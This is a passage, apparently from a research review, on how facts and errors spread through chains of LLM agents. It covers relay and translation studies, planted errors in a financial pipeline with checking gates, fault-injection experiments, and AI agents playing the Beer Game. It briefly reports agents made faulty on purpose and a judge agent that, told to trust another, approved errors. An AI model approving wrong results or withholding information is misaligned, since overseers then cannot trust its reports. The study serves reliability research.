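*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) found that chains of agents converged and lost information at the same time. Each chain had 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.0 Flash, and each starting text went through 100 chains. In one study, ten texts presented the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". The texts initially spanned 4.81 points on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 hops they spanned 0.60 points, and all scored close to 4.4.

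Over the whole chain, the differences between texts shrank to about 12% of their original size, a gain of about 0.12. But some assertive texts had dropped by as much as 2.6 points in assertiveness, and some hesitant ones had risen by as much as 1.78. A reader of the final versions could hardly tell which source had presented its claims as speculation.

In another study, Ghafouri and Ferrara followed 26 facts from a short news article. After 100 hops, an average of 8.8 facts remained, and the text had shrunk from 195 words to about 50. The town's name survived in every chain. Percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared, with half-lives of one to three hops. When the researchers then asked for a version for human readers, the number of facts hardly changed.

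A relay model with a constant γ per hop does not fit this pattern. A chain that lost facts at a constant rate and ended with 8.8 after 100 hops would lose about 1.1 percent of its remaining facts at each hop, so it would still have 21 after 20 hops. The real chains had fallen to about nine by then and stayed near that number. The loss probably levelled off largely because each agent was told to share "the important parts" of the message. An agent that receives 50 words of essentials has much less to cut than one that receives 200 words.

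The damage may be hard for people to notice. Human participants rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

### Translation and the effect of instructions

A translation should keep everything in the original, so an agent has less reason to cut details when translating. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each result into individual claims and checked them against the original.

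The loss depended heavily on the language. On news articles, Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy between four and five times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral-7B about five times as fast. A Thai chain that used both models did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. In chains that passed through four other languages each round, the factual accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had dropped to 0.054 by the tenth round and fell only to 0.04 over the next 90 rounds.

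In the original version of one article, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because a rock had fallen off it. After fifty, a rock had hit the bus, and the bus received $50,000 in compensation. After a hundred, the compensation went to a small car. Later mistakes seem to build on earlier ones, as if the model were changing an incoherent story to make it coherent. But this is a single example, and the accuracy score does not distinguish inherited errors from new ones.

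Mohamed and colleagues reduced the loss in two ways, each tested with Llama on 30 news articles. The first was to set the sampling temperature close to zero. Accuracy then dropped slightly in the first two rounds of French translation and held steady afterward, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Lower randomness presumably lets the text reach a version that translation and back-translation reproduce exactly. The second way was to use a stricter prompt with detailed guidelines for the translator, which preserved more facts than a one-line request.

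The instructions given to agents can determine an experiment's conclusion. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports a replication of an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 agents appeared to pass on messages with high fidelity. Each agent in that study had instructions to transmit the message "as accurately as possible". The replication used 20 starting texts, 15 transmissions and five runs per text under each of three conditions: the original instruction, no instruction about accuracy, and an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible.

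Without the accuracy instruction, similarity to the original text fell significantly faster, so the instruction had produced much of the reported fidelity and not the distortion. The researchers found no significant difference between the neutral condition and the deliberately inaccurate one (P = 0.079), but this is only weak evidence that the two are alike. Their measure compares the overall meaning of two texts, so one wrong name or number may barely change the score.

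### Message formats and a planted error

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) counted how many facts survived as agents relayed a message. Each message was a work briefing with 12 invented facts, such as a person's role, a deadline or a version number. In chains of six agents, each agent had to reissue the complete briefing in one of five formats. After each agent's turn, a strong model answered 12 questions using only the current message, and a program checked the answers.

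Relay agents running on a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, lost almost nothing. After six hops, the messages still yielded at least 97.3 percent of the correct answers in every format. Accuracy was 100 percent when the agents wrote ordinary prose and were told to include every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. This prose also used 26 percent fewer tokens than JSON, a common data format. In the other formats, most of the small loss occurred when the first agent converted the briefing, rather than on later hops. In a separate test, each agent also had to identify the most urgent item before passing the briefing on. This raised token use by 24 to 53 percent but changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

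The format mattered much more with a weak model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows the share of facts whose exact wording appeared in the message and the loss of correct answers on the question test.

| Format | Facts present after 1 hop | Facts present after 6 hops | Points lost | Points lost on the question test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with a precision instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 | 14.5 |
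| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 | 21.8 |
| JSON with six fixed headings | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Lines of subject, relation and object | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Lines of label and value | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 | 14.2 |

With JSON, the weak model lost many facts at the first hop but very few afterwards. Zeng suggests that fixed headings give each fact a stable place in the next message. Both line-based formats kept losing facts, so structure alone was not enough to prevent loss. After six hops, precise prose still retained slightly more facts than JSON. If each format kept losing facts at its current rate, JSON would overtake precise prose after nine or ten hops.

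Zeng also used the weak model to test whether relays correct errors. After the third hop, each chain continued in two versions, one unchanged and one in which a program had replaced a person's name with a wrong one. Three hops later, the wrong name was still in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format, and the right name in 86 to 100 percent. The agents preserved true and false names about equally well, so the gain was close to 1.

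The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other 11 facts. The data rule out a loss of more than 3 points for the lines of subject, relation and object, but only of more than 13 points for free prose. The wrong name was also hard to correct, because nothing else in the briefing revealed the right one. An agent might still notice a wrong total if the message also contained the items that should add up to it.

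### When agents must change the message

Zeng attributes collapses like the one in Ao and colleagues' five-agent relay to tasks that require agents to transform the content instead of copying it.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much models damage documents when transforming them, using pairs of edits that should restore the original. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one ledger in date order. Ten such pairs make a chain of 20 hops. The researchers tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation, and wrote a program for each field to compare the contents of the result with the original.

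The table gives the average similarity to the original for five of the models. The last column shows what the similarity would be after 20 hops if every pair of edits reduced it by the same proportion as the first pair.

| Model | After 2 hops | After 10 hops | After 20 hops | After 20 hops at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
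| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. This was far more than Zeng's strong relay lost in copying, but the chain was longer and so were the documents. Short tests again predicted performance over long chains poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two hops but 16 points apart after 20. The four models tested with tools for editing files and running code lost an average of 6 percentage points more with the tools than without them.

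All five models lost content more slowly as the chain went on. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding, but the averages do not show inherited errors speeding up the damage. The slowdown may occur because the most fragile details disappear first, or because the average combines robust documents with fragile ones, whose scores soon have little further to fall. An error could still grow within a single document without showing up in the average.

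### Notes about unfinished work

An agent may also leave out information because it does not yet know that the information matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one game, the player must turn two dials to the settings shown by two lamps and press two buttons in the right order within a few moves. Nothing on the screen explains any of this. The complete rules of every game fit into a 300-character note, and with such a note all six models averaged at least 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 5.

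Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered all of them with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain received a note of at most 300 characters. After its round, it wrote a new note based on the old one and what it had just seen. The layout changed every round, so a general rule could help the next player, but repeating a successful sequence of moves could not.

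Scores rose along the chain, but more slowly than the single agent's. In the last four rounds, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.12 in the chain, 4.57 with full memory and 2.21 with no information. The much weaker GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 1.94, 2.52 and 1.30. The chain lost between 19 and 48 percent of the improvement from full memory, depending on the model.

To find the cause, Liu took the ten games on which a model had lost the most and changed one feature of the chain at a time. These are the average scores for GPT-6.1 Sol:

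| What the next agent receives | What the note's writer can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A note of 300 characters | The previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of 300 characters | The full record of all rounds so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory (a single agent throughout) | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as an agent that had played all the rounds itself, so changing agents did not in itself hurt performance. Relaying the game through short notes did, and most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Letting the writer read the full record recovered 70 percent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol, 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. These figures may exaggerate the benefit because of how the games were chosen. Over all 56 games, the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64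 points that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or 61 percent.

Longer notes also helped. With 1,500 characters, ordinary notes raised the score on the ten games from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because they had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. It made little difference to ask for a different kind of note, such as one listing which rules the writer had confirmed, which it had ruled out and which were still open.

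Liu attributes the loss to rules that become clear only when a player compares several rounds. An agent that has seen one round cannot tell which odd details will matter, so it leaves them out, and no later agent can recover them. The results support this explanation. The chain lost only 0.03 points in games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two rounds when it kept its memory, but 1.01 points in games that took it more than four rounds or that it never solved.

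With GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct rule in one of Liu's notes was still correct in the next note in 89 percent of cases, while the next note repeated a false rule in only 60 percent of cases and corrected it in 16 percent. At these rates, about 70 percent of correct rules but only 22 percent of false ones would survive three hops, whereas Zeng's relays kept true and false names almost equally often. This difference is probably because each of Liu's agents played a round and could compare the note with its own evidence. But Liu did not plant the false rules at random, so they may have differed from the correct ones in other ways. When a rule was missing from a note, the next note supplied it in only 14 percent of cases.

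### Fresh loss and inherited error

Most of the damage in these experiments comes from new losses or errors at each step. Zeng's weak relays dropped facts at every hop, the models in Laban and colleagues' experiments damaged documents with each round of edits, and repeated translation at normal temperatures kept introducing mistakes. Liu's chains lost observations at every handover, even while their notes improved. In all these cases, the result can move further from the original (or from what a single agent would have learned) even if no inherited error grows.

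Some chains stabilized. Zeng's strong relays stayed almost unchanged after the first hop, as did the translations at near-zero temperature after the second round. Ghafouri and Ferrara's news article stopped losing facts after about 20 hops. The tone and style scores from Perez and colleagues' chains cannot show whether factual errors stabilized.

None of the relay experiments here establishes that an inherited error grew. Zeng ran the only direct test by planting a wrong name, which remained a single wrong fact, but no other fact in the briefing depended on it. A wrong cost figure could cause a second error if a later agent used it to calculate a profit.

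## False claims in sequential agent pipelines

In most pipelines, each agent changes what it receives, for example by rewriting a draft, computing a ratio or turning a plan into code. The agent can remove an error it inherits, but it may also draw new false conclusions from that error. Experimental results seem to conflict on which happens more often. In one experiment, three agents in a row cut a measure of false content by more than a third. In another, wrong numbers passed through several agents and often reached the final report.

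### A chain whose hallucination score falls

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi and colleagues ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, including vaccines and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a prompt. Each later agent received the prompt and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new version.

To score an answer, the researchers split it into individual factual claims. A program compared the meaning of each claim with a list of verified facts, and a language model judged whether the claim had support. Together they gave each claim a value between 0 and 1, and the hallucination score is the average of these values. A separate factual accuracy score measures how well the answer agrees with the verified facts.

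| Chain | Hallucination score, first agent | Last agent | Last divided by first | Factual accuracy, first agent | Last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.837 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.645 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

Jamshidi and colleagues define the amplification factor as the last score divided by the first. The last score also includes new errors, so the factor does not measure how much an inherited error grows.

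An agent can lower an answer's hallucination score by deleting claims, but this can also lower its accuracy. Suppose an answer makes six true claims and four false ones, and the next agent cuts three of the false ones and one of the true ones. The false share drops from 40 to 17 percent, but the answer now states five correct facts instead of six, so it gets a lower accuracy score if accuracy is measured by how many of the verified facts an answer contains.

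The researchers also matched claims from one answer to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2 percent of them, deleted 11.4 percent and damaged or needlessly removed another 3.8 percent that had been true. A further 48 percent remained wrong to some degree: 21.3 percent unchanged, 19.4 percent in a weaker form and 7.3 percent in a worse one.

Under the formulas, even a fully supported claim gets a hallucination score above zero, so a score of 0.272 does not mean that 27 percent of the claims are false. The comparison by meaning may also barely change when a number is wrong, which leaves the language model's judgement as the only way to detect the error.

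### The order of the models

Part of the improvement comes from which model wrote last. GPT-5.3's average score over all runs equals the mean of the two first-agent scores, and LLaMA-3-70B's average matches the third agent's score to six decimal places. So in the main runs, GPT-5.3 evidently always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third.

Another comparison, covering all six orders, helps separate the two effects. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with LLaMA last, 0.286 or 0.304 with DeepSeek last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 in third place and 0.42 in first place, which suggests that reading the earlier answers helped. This difference is about 60 percent of the drop in the main three-agent runs, and the rest probably reflects the switch to LLaMA.

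The loss of accuracy may have more to do with LLaMA's way of writing than with the length of the chain. Accuracy was 0.789 or 0.791 when GPT-5.3 wrote last, about the same as when it wrote first, but 0.769 or 0.772 when LLaMA wrote last. A single agent with retrieved documents was more accurate than any of these chains, scoring 0.798 in one comparison and 0.815 in another.

### When every agent sees every earlier answer

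Access to all the earlier answers lets an agent restore a fact that the previous agent dropped, but it also lets an error bypass an agent that would have corrected it. Suppose each agent adopts half of the error in every answer it reads. In a strict chain, where each agent reads only the latest answer, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If each agent reads all the earlier answers instead, the third agent adopts half of 1 and half of 0.5, for a total error of 0.75. The fourth agent's error is 1.13 and the fifth's is 1.69, so the error grows even though each agent adopts only half of the error in any one answer.

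An agent that reads many answers may rely less on each one, which would slow or stop this growth. Chains of five and seven agents would test that, and runs with a planted error would isolate the part of the error that agents inherit. Jamshidi and colleagues include both in their experimental design but report no results for either. Their evidence for damping therefore covers at most two hops and does not measure a gain.

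### From a raw figure to an approved conclusion

Singh and Pawar describe four states that a wrong number passes through in their financial pipeline. It starts as a raw fact, which anyone with the company's filing can check. The analyst turns it into a derived figure, and the writer turns that figure into narrative. The error reaches the fourth state, which they call invisible, when the reviewer approves the report.

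In the Boeing example, the false cost of $71.2 billion and the 8.3 percent rise imply a cost of about $65.7 billion for the previous year. If that figure was right, the true cost of $63.1 billion was a fall of 4 percent. The change of state made one number wrong by 13 percent and reversed the trend, so the writer explains a rise that never happened.

To find out whether errors become harder to detect, Singh and Pawar checked the output of every agent in two ways. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to sources, and a program compared the numbers with the correct ones. The table gives the share of the 346 planted errors that each method found.

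| Output checked | GPT-4o | Program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline itself hides errors, but a checker also misses false numbers that have dropped out of the text. In the unchecked run described earlier, which used another model, the share of planted numbers still in the text fell from 96.8 to 60.7 percent. If numbers disappeared at a similar rate in both runs, GPT-4o found about 74 percent of those present at the start and about 84 percent of those present at the end. The false numbers that stayed in the text may therefore have become no harder to detect. The 23.7 percent of errors that both methods missed in the final report may also include many that the writer had left out.

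A false claim derived from a planted number, such as the 8.3 percent rise, is a more serious problem because it can remain after the number itself is gone. Singh and Pawar counted the planted numbers but not the false claims derived from them, so their experiment does not show how often this happens.

A checker without sources also finds errors more easily in some kinds of numbers than in others. Singh and Pawar had four other models examine the raw figures. Depending on the model, the checkers found 71 to 98 percent of the wrong percentages but only 49 to 86 percent of the wrong dollar amounts. A profit margin that is ten points too high often looks odd, while a company's costs can be 15 percent too high and still seem plausible. The planted errors changed amounts by 15 to 40 percent, and smaller ones would probably be harder to find.

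### How many errors pass every boundary

Singh and Pawar next placed a checking program, which they call a gate, at each of the three hops. A gate compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones and attached a correction to any that were wrong. The first gate caught 75.4 percent of the planted errors, the second 51.7 percent and the third 10.7 percent. The shares that escaped were therefore 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 percent. Multiplying them gives the predicted share that passes all three:

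0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

In the experiment, 16.2 percent of the planted numbers appeared in the final report with gates, compared with 60.7 percent without them. When the program ran only after the last agent, 58.4 percent remained because no later agent could use the correction.

Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between 10.6 and 16.2 percent to numbers that agents had rounded or written in another unit. The multiplication is also wrong in principle, because it assumes that each gate catches its usual share of the errors that earlier gates missed. Together, the three gates caught 76.9 percent of the errors, only 1.5 points more than the first gate alone. The second and third gates caught about 6 percent of the errors that passed the first, while the formula assumes 57 percent. The remaining 23.1 percent of the errors passed all three gates, more than twice the prediction. Fewer reached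 the final report, presumably because later agents left some of the numbers out.

The gates all use the same matching rules, so a number in an unusual format can get past all of them. Adding more gates of the same kind would help little.

The escape rates also make errors in narrative look much harder to catch than they were. Singh and Pawar take the 89.3 percent rate as a sign that such errors are almost impossible to recover, but only 24.6 percent of the planted numbers were still in the text when the third gate ran, because the earlier gates had already removed many. Of the numbers still present at each gate, the three gates caught about 78, 74 and 43 percent, so errors did become harder to catch in narrative.

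Singh and Pawar expect that an unchecked pipeline of six agents would let more than 60.7 percent of errors through. In their data, however, the share of planted numbers in the text fell at every hop, so a longer pipeline would probably contain fewer of them, though it could still contain more false conclusions.

### Which structures tolerate a faulty agent

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted errors into its messages. The systems worked on programming, arithmetic, translation and text comparison, and their performance was scored from 0 to 100.

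The average score fell by 23.7 points in linear systems, where work moves in one direction. It fell by 10.5 points in flat systems, where agents exchange messages as equals, and by 5.5 points in hierarchical ones, where some agents discuss the work and one has a higher role. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies do better because the higher-level agent sees several versions of the same answer. In one of their hierarchies, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, so the judge always had another answer to choose. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the program that the later agents worked on. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of message direction from the effect of having a second answer, and a chain with two independent writers might do much better.

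The task mattered about as much as the structure. Faulty agents lowered programming scores by 22.6 points, arithmetic by 9.9, text comparison by 5.4 and translation by 4.7. The results may exaggerate the differences between structures, because one of the linear systems and one of the flat ones ran only on programming, while both hierarchies ran on all four tasks.

In MetaGPT, a linear system modelled on a software company, the programming score was 22.0 when the product manager agent was faulty and 26.8 when the engineer agent was faulty. This fits the idea that mistakes earlier in the chain do more damage, but the difference is only about eight problems out of 164.

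The harm from errors was not proportional to their size, so a single gain cannot describe how these systems amplify them. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40 to 60 percent, the scores of three systems improved, because the other agents noticed the problem and asked for corrections. Sometimes an inserted error also led an agent to fix an existing bug.

Instructions also made a large difference. In a linear system of three agents, a faulty programmer agent lowered the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. When Huang and colleagues told every agent that it could challenge the others' work, the score rose to 70.7. The agents could evidently recognise many of the errors but had not acted on them without this instruction.

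In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced 15 types of fault into three systems, each running on either GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. They measured how many tasks a system still solved with a fault, out of those it normally solves. The table compares MetaGPT with Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has one agent that judges each answer and can send it back for revision.

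| Fault | MetaGPT (linear) | Table-Critic (revision loop) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague request from the user | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| An agent told to trust another blindly | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

The loop helped much less when the fault was in the user's request, presumably because the judge had no correct version to compare the answer with. Its success also depended on the judge's independence. When Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the other agent's answers, GPT-5 mostly obeyed and approved the errors, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction. Giving an agent the role of reviewer does not by itself protect a system. In five of six systems that Xie and colleagues tested, some of which had reviewers, every agent eventually adopted a planted error.

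MetaGPT wrote programs while Table-Critic read tables, so they differed in more than structure. Comparing faults within MetaGPT avoids this problem. Its agents can all read a shared pool of messages. When a fault removed important information from one message, the system still solved over 90 percent of its usual tasks. When a fault inserted false claims, it solved 45 percent with GPT-5 and 23 percent with DeepSeek-V3. An agent can find missing information elsewhere in the pool, but to correct a false claim it has to notice a conflict and decide which version is right. Formatting errors in tool commands were easy to repair because the tool rejected the command and the agent could try again.

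Problems between agents are also common when no one plants a fault. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures from seven systems into 14 types. Misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input, made up 32.3 percent of the failures, and task verification problems made up 23.5 percent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports the same totals and divides the verification problems into three kinds. A check was missing or incomplete in 8.2 percent of all failures, a check approved a wrong result in 9.1 percent, and an agent stopped too early in 6.2 percent.

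### Why some chains damp errors and others spread them

The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* wrote about common textbook subjects, so even without a source document, each model could compare a claim about DNA, for example, with what it had learned in training. This independent evidence can stop errors from building up, as the relay calculations showed. But few models can reproduce Boeing's costs for a particular year from training, so Singh and Pawar's analyst had little choice but to rely on the researcher's figure.

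Access to a source helps only if the agent uses it. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, a wrong draft overrode some of the receiving agents' correct answers even though those agents had their own evidence. Labelling the draft as unverified tool output did not significantly change how often this happened, and explicitly telling the agents to give the evidence priority did not reduce it. By contrast, Huang and colleagues got a large benefit from inviting agents to challenge one another. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can test a program by working through an example, whereas a passage of text is often open to the draft's interpretation.

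Repairs have a large effect over a long run, as they do in the right-or-wrong recursion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a single agent that takes 100 steps. At each step, a correct run has a 3 percent chance of picking up an error, and a run that already contains an error has a 5 percent chance of failing. Without repairs, about one run in ten reaches the end without failing. If the agent also has a 25 percent chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about six in ten do. Halving the rate of new errors without adding repairs would raise this to only about three in ten.

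The same chain can look safe or dangerous depending on the measure. An average over claims improves with every error removed, but a program may fail because of one wrong line. If an agent cuts the share of faulty lines in a 50-line program from 4 to 2 percent, and errors occur independently, the chance that the program contains at least one falls only from 87 to 64 percent. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found programming so much more fragile than translation.

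The work each agent does also affects how easily later agents can check a claim. In *Hallucination Cascade*, every agent wrote another answer to the same question, so the next agent could assess a false claim directly. In the financial pipeline, the analyst and the writer changed the form of the information. Checking the phrase "significant cost headwinds" means finding the growth rate behind it and then the two figures used to calculate that rate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a forecasting pipeline, which gave a confident probability because no later stage had checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

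These differences occur together, so the experiments cannot show how much each one contributes. *Hallucination Cascade* uses familiar subjects, an average score and repeated rewriting, while Singh and Pawar's study uses obscure figures, a count of planted numbers and a new form at each hop. A direct test would plant the same wrong number in a single pipeline, give later agents the source documents in half the runs, and count every false statement that depends on that number. A rising count would be evidence of amplification, which neither study has measured.

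## Order swings in supply chains run by AI agents

Each order has a size, so researchers can measure directly whether a disturbance grows from one agent to the next in a supply chain. A supply chain also resembles a line of vehicles more closely than a report-writing pipeline does. The companies form a line from shop to factory, the signals between them are numbers, deliveries take weeks, and each company mainly sees its neighbour's orders. Disturbances travel from the customer towards the factory. Unlike in a line of cars, goods flow the other way, so a shortage at the factory can delay deliveries to the shop.

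### The Beer Game

Researchers usually study such chains with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from around 1960. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain, and the factory decides how many to produce. The players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Unsold beer costs money to store, and a player who runs out pays a penalty until the missing cases are delivered. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a stored case costs 0.50 a week and a missing one costs 1.00. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and delivery takes another two. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after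 that.

This single change is enough to cause large swings in human players' orders, and the swings get larger towards the factory. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, call this the bullwhip effect, in which orders to a supplier vary more than sales to the buyer and the distortion grows as it moves upstream. They give the example of Procter & Gamble, whose distributors' orders for diapers varied more than consumer demand could explain.

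Lee and colleagues first describe a case in which order swings don't grow. If demand is stable, supply is unlimited, placing an order costs nothing and prices never change, the cheapest policy is to refill the stock to a fixed level. Each order then equals the previous period's sales, a gain of exactly 1. Swings grow when one of these conditions fails. Companies order extra after a good week if they forecast from recent sales, and they inflate their orders to secure a larger share if they expect a shortage. They also batch their orders when each one has a fixed cost, and stock up during temporary discounts. In the Beer Game, where prices are constant and no two buyers compete for the same beer, forecasting is the main remaining cause of these four.

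Researchers disagree about whether the growth is a mistake. Sterman, who ran the game with human players in 1989, blamed "misperceptions of feedback", meaning that players forgot about beer they had ordered but not yet received, and ordered it again. Lee and colleagues agree that this happens but prove that a retailer who makes no mistakes can also amplify demand. Suppose half of any deviation from average sales carries over to the next week, and deliveries take three weeks. If sales rise by 10 cases from one week to the next, the cost-minimising retailer orders those 10 and about 9 more, because the rise predicts higher sales to come. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the variance of the retailer's orders is then 2.8 times the variance of sales.

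Order swings that grow along a supply chain do not prove that an AI agent has made an error. Errors are easier to detect when demand is independent and has a known distribution, because the best policy is then to pass orders on unchanged.

### How forecasting makes orders swing

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, calculated how much a common forecasting rule amplifies independent demand. A retailer averages the last p weeks of sales and sets its stock target at L times this average, where L is the number of weeks that a delivery takes. Each order replaces the last week's sales and adjusts for the change in the target. With D(t) for sales in week t, the order is

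q(t) = D(t−1) + (L/p)·[D(t−1) − D(t−p−1)]

The term in brackets appears because the newest week enters the average as the oldest one leaves it. Since the two weeks are independent, their variances add, and the ratio of the variance of orders to the variance of sales is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², or

Var(q)/Var(D) = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

If the retailer also holds safety stock based on its recent forecast errors, the ratio is at least this large. Longer delivery times raise the ratio, and longer averaging periods lower it.

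With the Beer Game's total delay of three weeks and a five-week average, the variance ratio is 1 + 1.2 + 0.72 = 2.92. The gain is the square root of this, about 1.71. Chen and colleagues show that the ratios multiply along the chain when each company forecasts from the orders it receives. If every company sees the actual customer demand instead, the variance at each stage follows the same formula, with L replaced by the sum of the delivery times up to that stage. The table gives the variance of orders relative to that of customer demand.

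| Stage | Each company sees only its neighbour's orders (at least) | Every company sees customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Wholesaler | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Distributor | 25 | 11 |
| Factory | 73 | 17 |

When companies share demand data, the variance of orders grows roughly with the square of the number of stages instead of exponentially. This is a large improvement, but the chain is still not string stable, because no single limit on the variance holds for chains of every length. Broadcasting the leader's motion can provide such a limit in a vehicle platoon. Sharing demand data does not provide one here, because each additional company lengthens the total delivery time that the forecast has to cover.

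The figure of 73 is a lower bound. If the companies hold no safety stock and can place negative orders, an exact calculation gives about 172, because all four amplify the same oscillations most. At L = 3 and p = 5, each company multiplies the amplitude of a ten-week cycle by 2.2 but passes on a permanent change at its original size. This rule never reduces an oscillation of any length, whereas even a badly tuned car damps fast ones.

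The supply chain also overreacts at first to a lasting change in demand. When customers go from buying 4 cases a week to 8, the retailer's next order is 10.4 cases, and the factory initially produces about 30. Averaging over 50 weeks instead of five would cut the lower bound at the factory from 73 to 1.6, but the forecast would take 50 weeks to adjust fully to the new demand.

The variance ratio also depends on the type of average. Exponential smoothing, which gives recent weeks more weight, has a ratio of 4.2 in this example when tuned to forecast as accurately as the five-week average.

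### Thirty games with the same customers

Long and colleagues gave each of the four positions to a separate language-model agent. Each agent's prompt listed its stock, its unfilled orders, the latest incoming order, its own last order and its last delivery. They ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model, with the same customers, prompts and rules.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
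|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

A company that tested GPT-5 mini once could have seen a cost far below the average or more than twice as high.

The best agent configuration, Qwen with a budget limit and access to current customer demand, had an average cost of 652 in a 20-week game, 80 percent below the average of 3,207 for teams of students. (Long and colleagues call this model Qwen-3 4B in their text, but their table of 20-week costs labels it Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.) However, a few very expensive games pulled the students' average up. The 11 teams' costs ranged from 696 to 8,785, after the researchers excluded a team with a cost of 208,920. The agents' average was 62 percent below the median team's cost of 1,735, and the best student team cost only 7 percent more than the agents. GPT-5 mini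 without any help cost a third less than the average team but 23 percent more than the median one.

To study reliability, Long and colleagues compared the orders that an agent placed in the same week of different runs. If q(k,t) is the order of agent k in week t, counting from the retailer, the ratio

Ψ(k,t) = Var[q(k,t)] / Var[q(k−1,t)]

divides the variance of one agent's order across the 30 runs by that of its downstream neighbour. They call it agent bullwhip when this ratio is above 1, or when the variance of a single agent's orders grows from week to week.

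In Qwen's games, orders varied more between runs further up the supply chain. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in every run, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and the factory's varied most. Each agent's orders also became less predictable as the game went on. An unusual order in an early week changes the stock, the unfilled orders and the beer in transit, which affects later decisions.

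Long and colleagues plot the spread of orders but report no values for Ψ, so their results do not give a gain per hop. Even when agents shrink the variation they inherit, the fresh variation each one adds can push the ratio above 1, as in the earlier recursion. The ratio then falls towards 1 along the chain, so a ratio that stayed well above 1 from the wholesaler to the factory would be better evidence that the agents amplify what they inherit.

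The growth in variance over time should also be interpreted cautiously. All the runs start from the same position, so the variance starts at zero and can only rise at first. Twenty-five weeks may be too short to show whether it would have levelled off.

### Variation from customers and variation from decisions

Orders can vary because customers behave differently or because the agents decide differently. Long and colleagues separate the two with the law of total variance:

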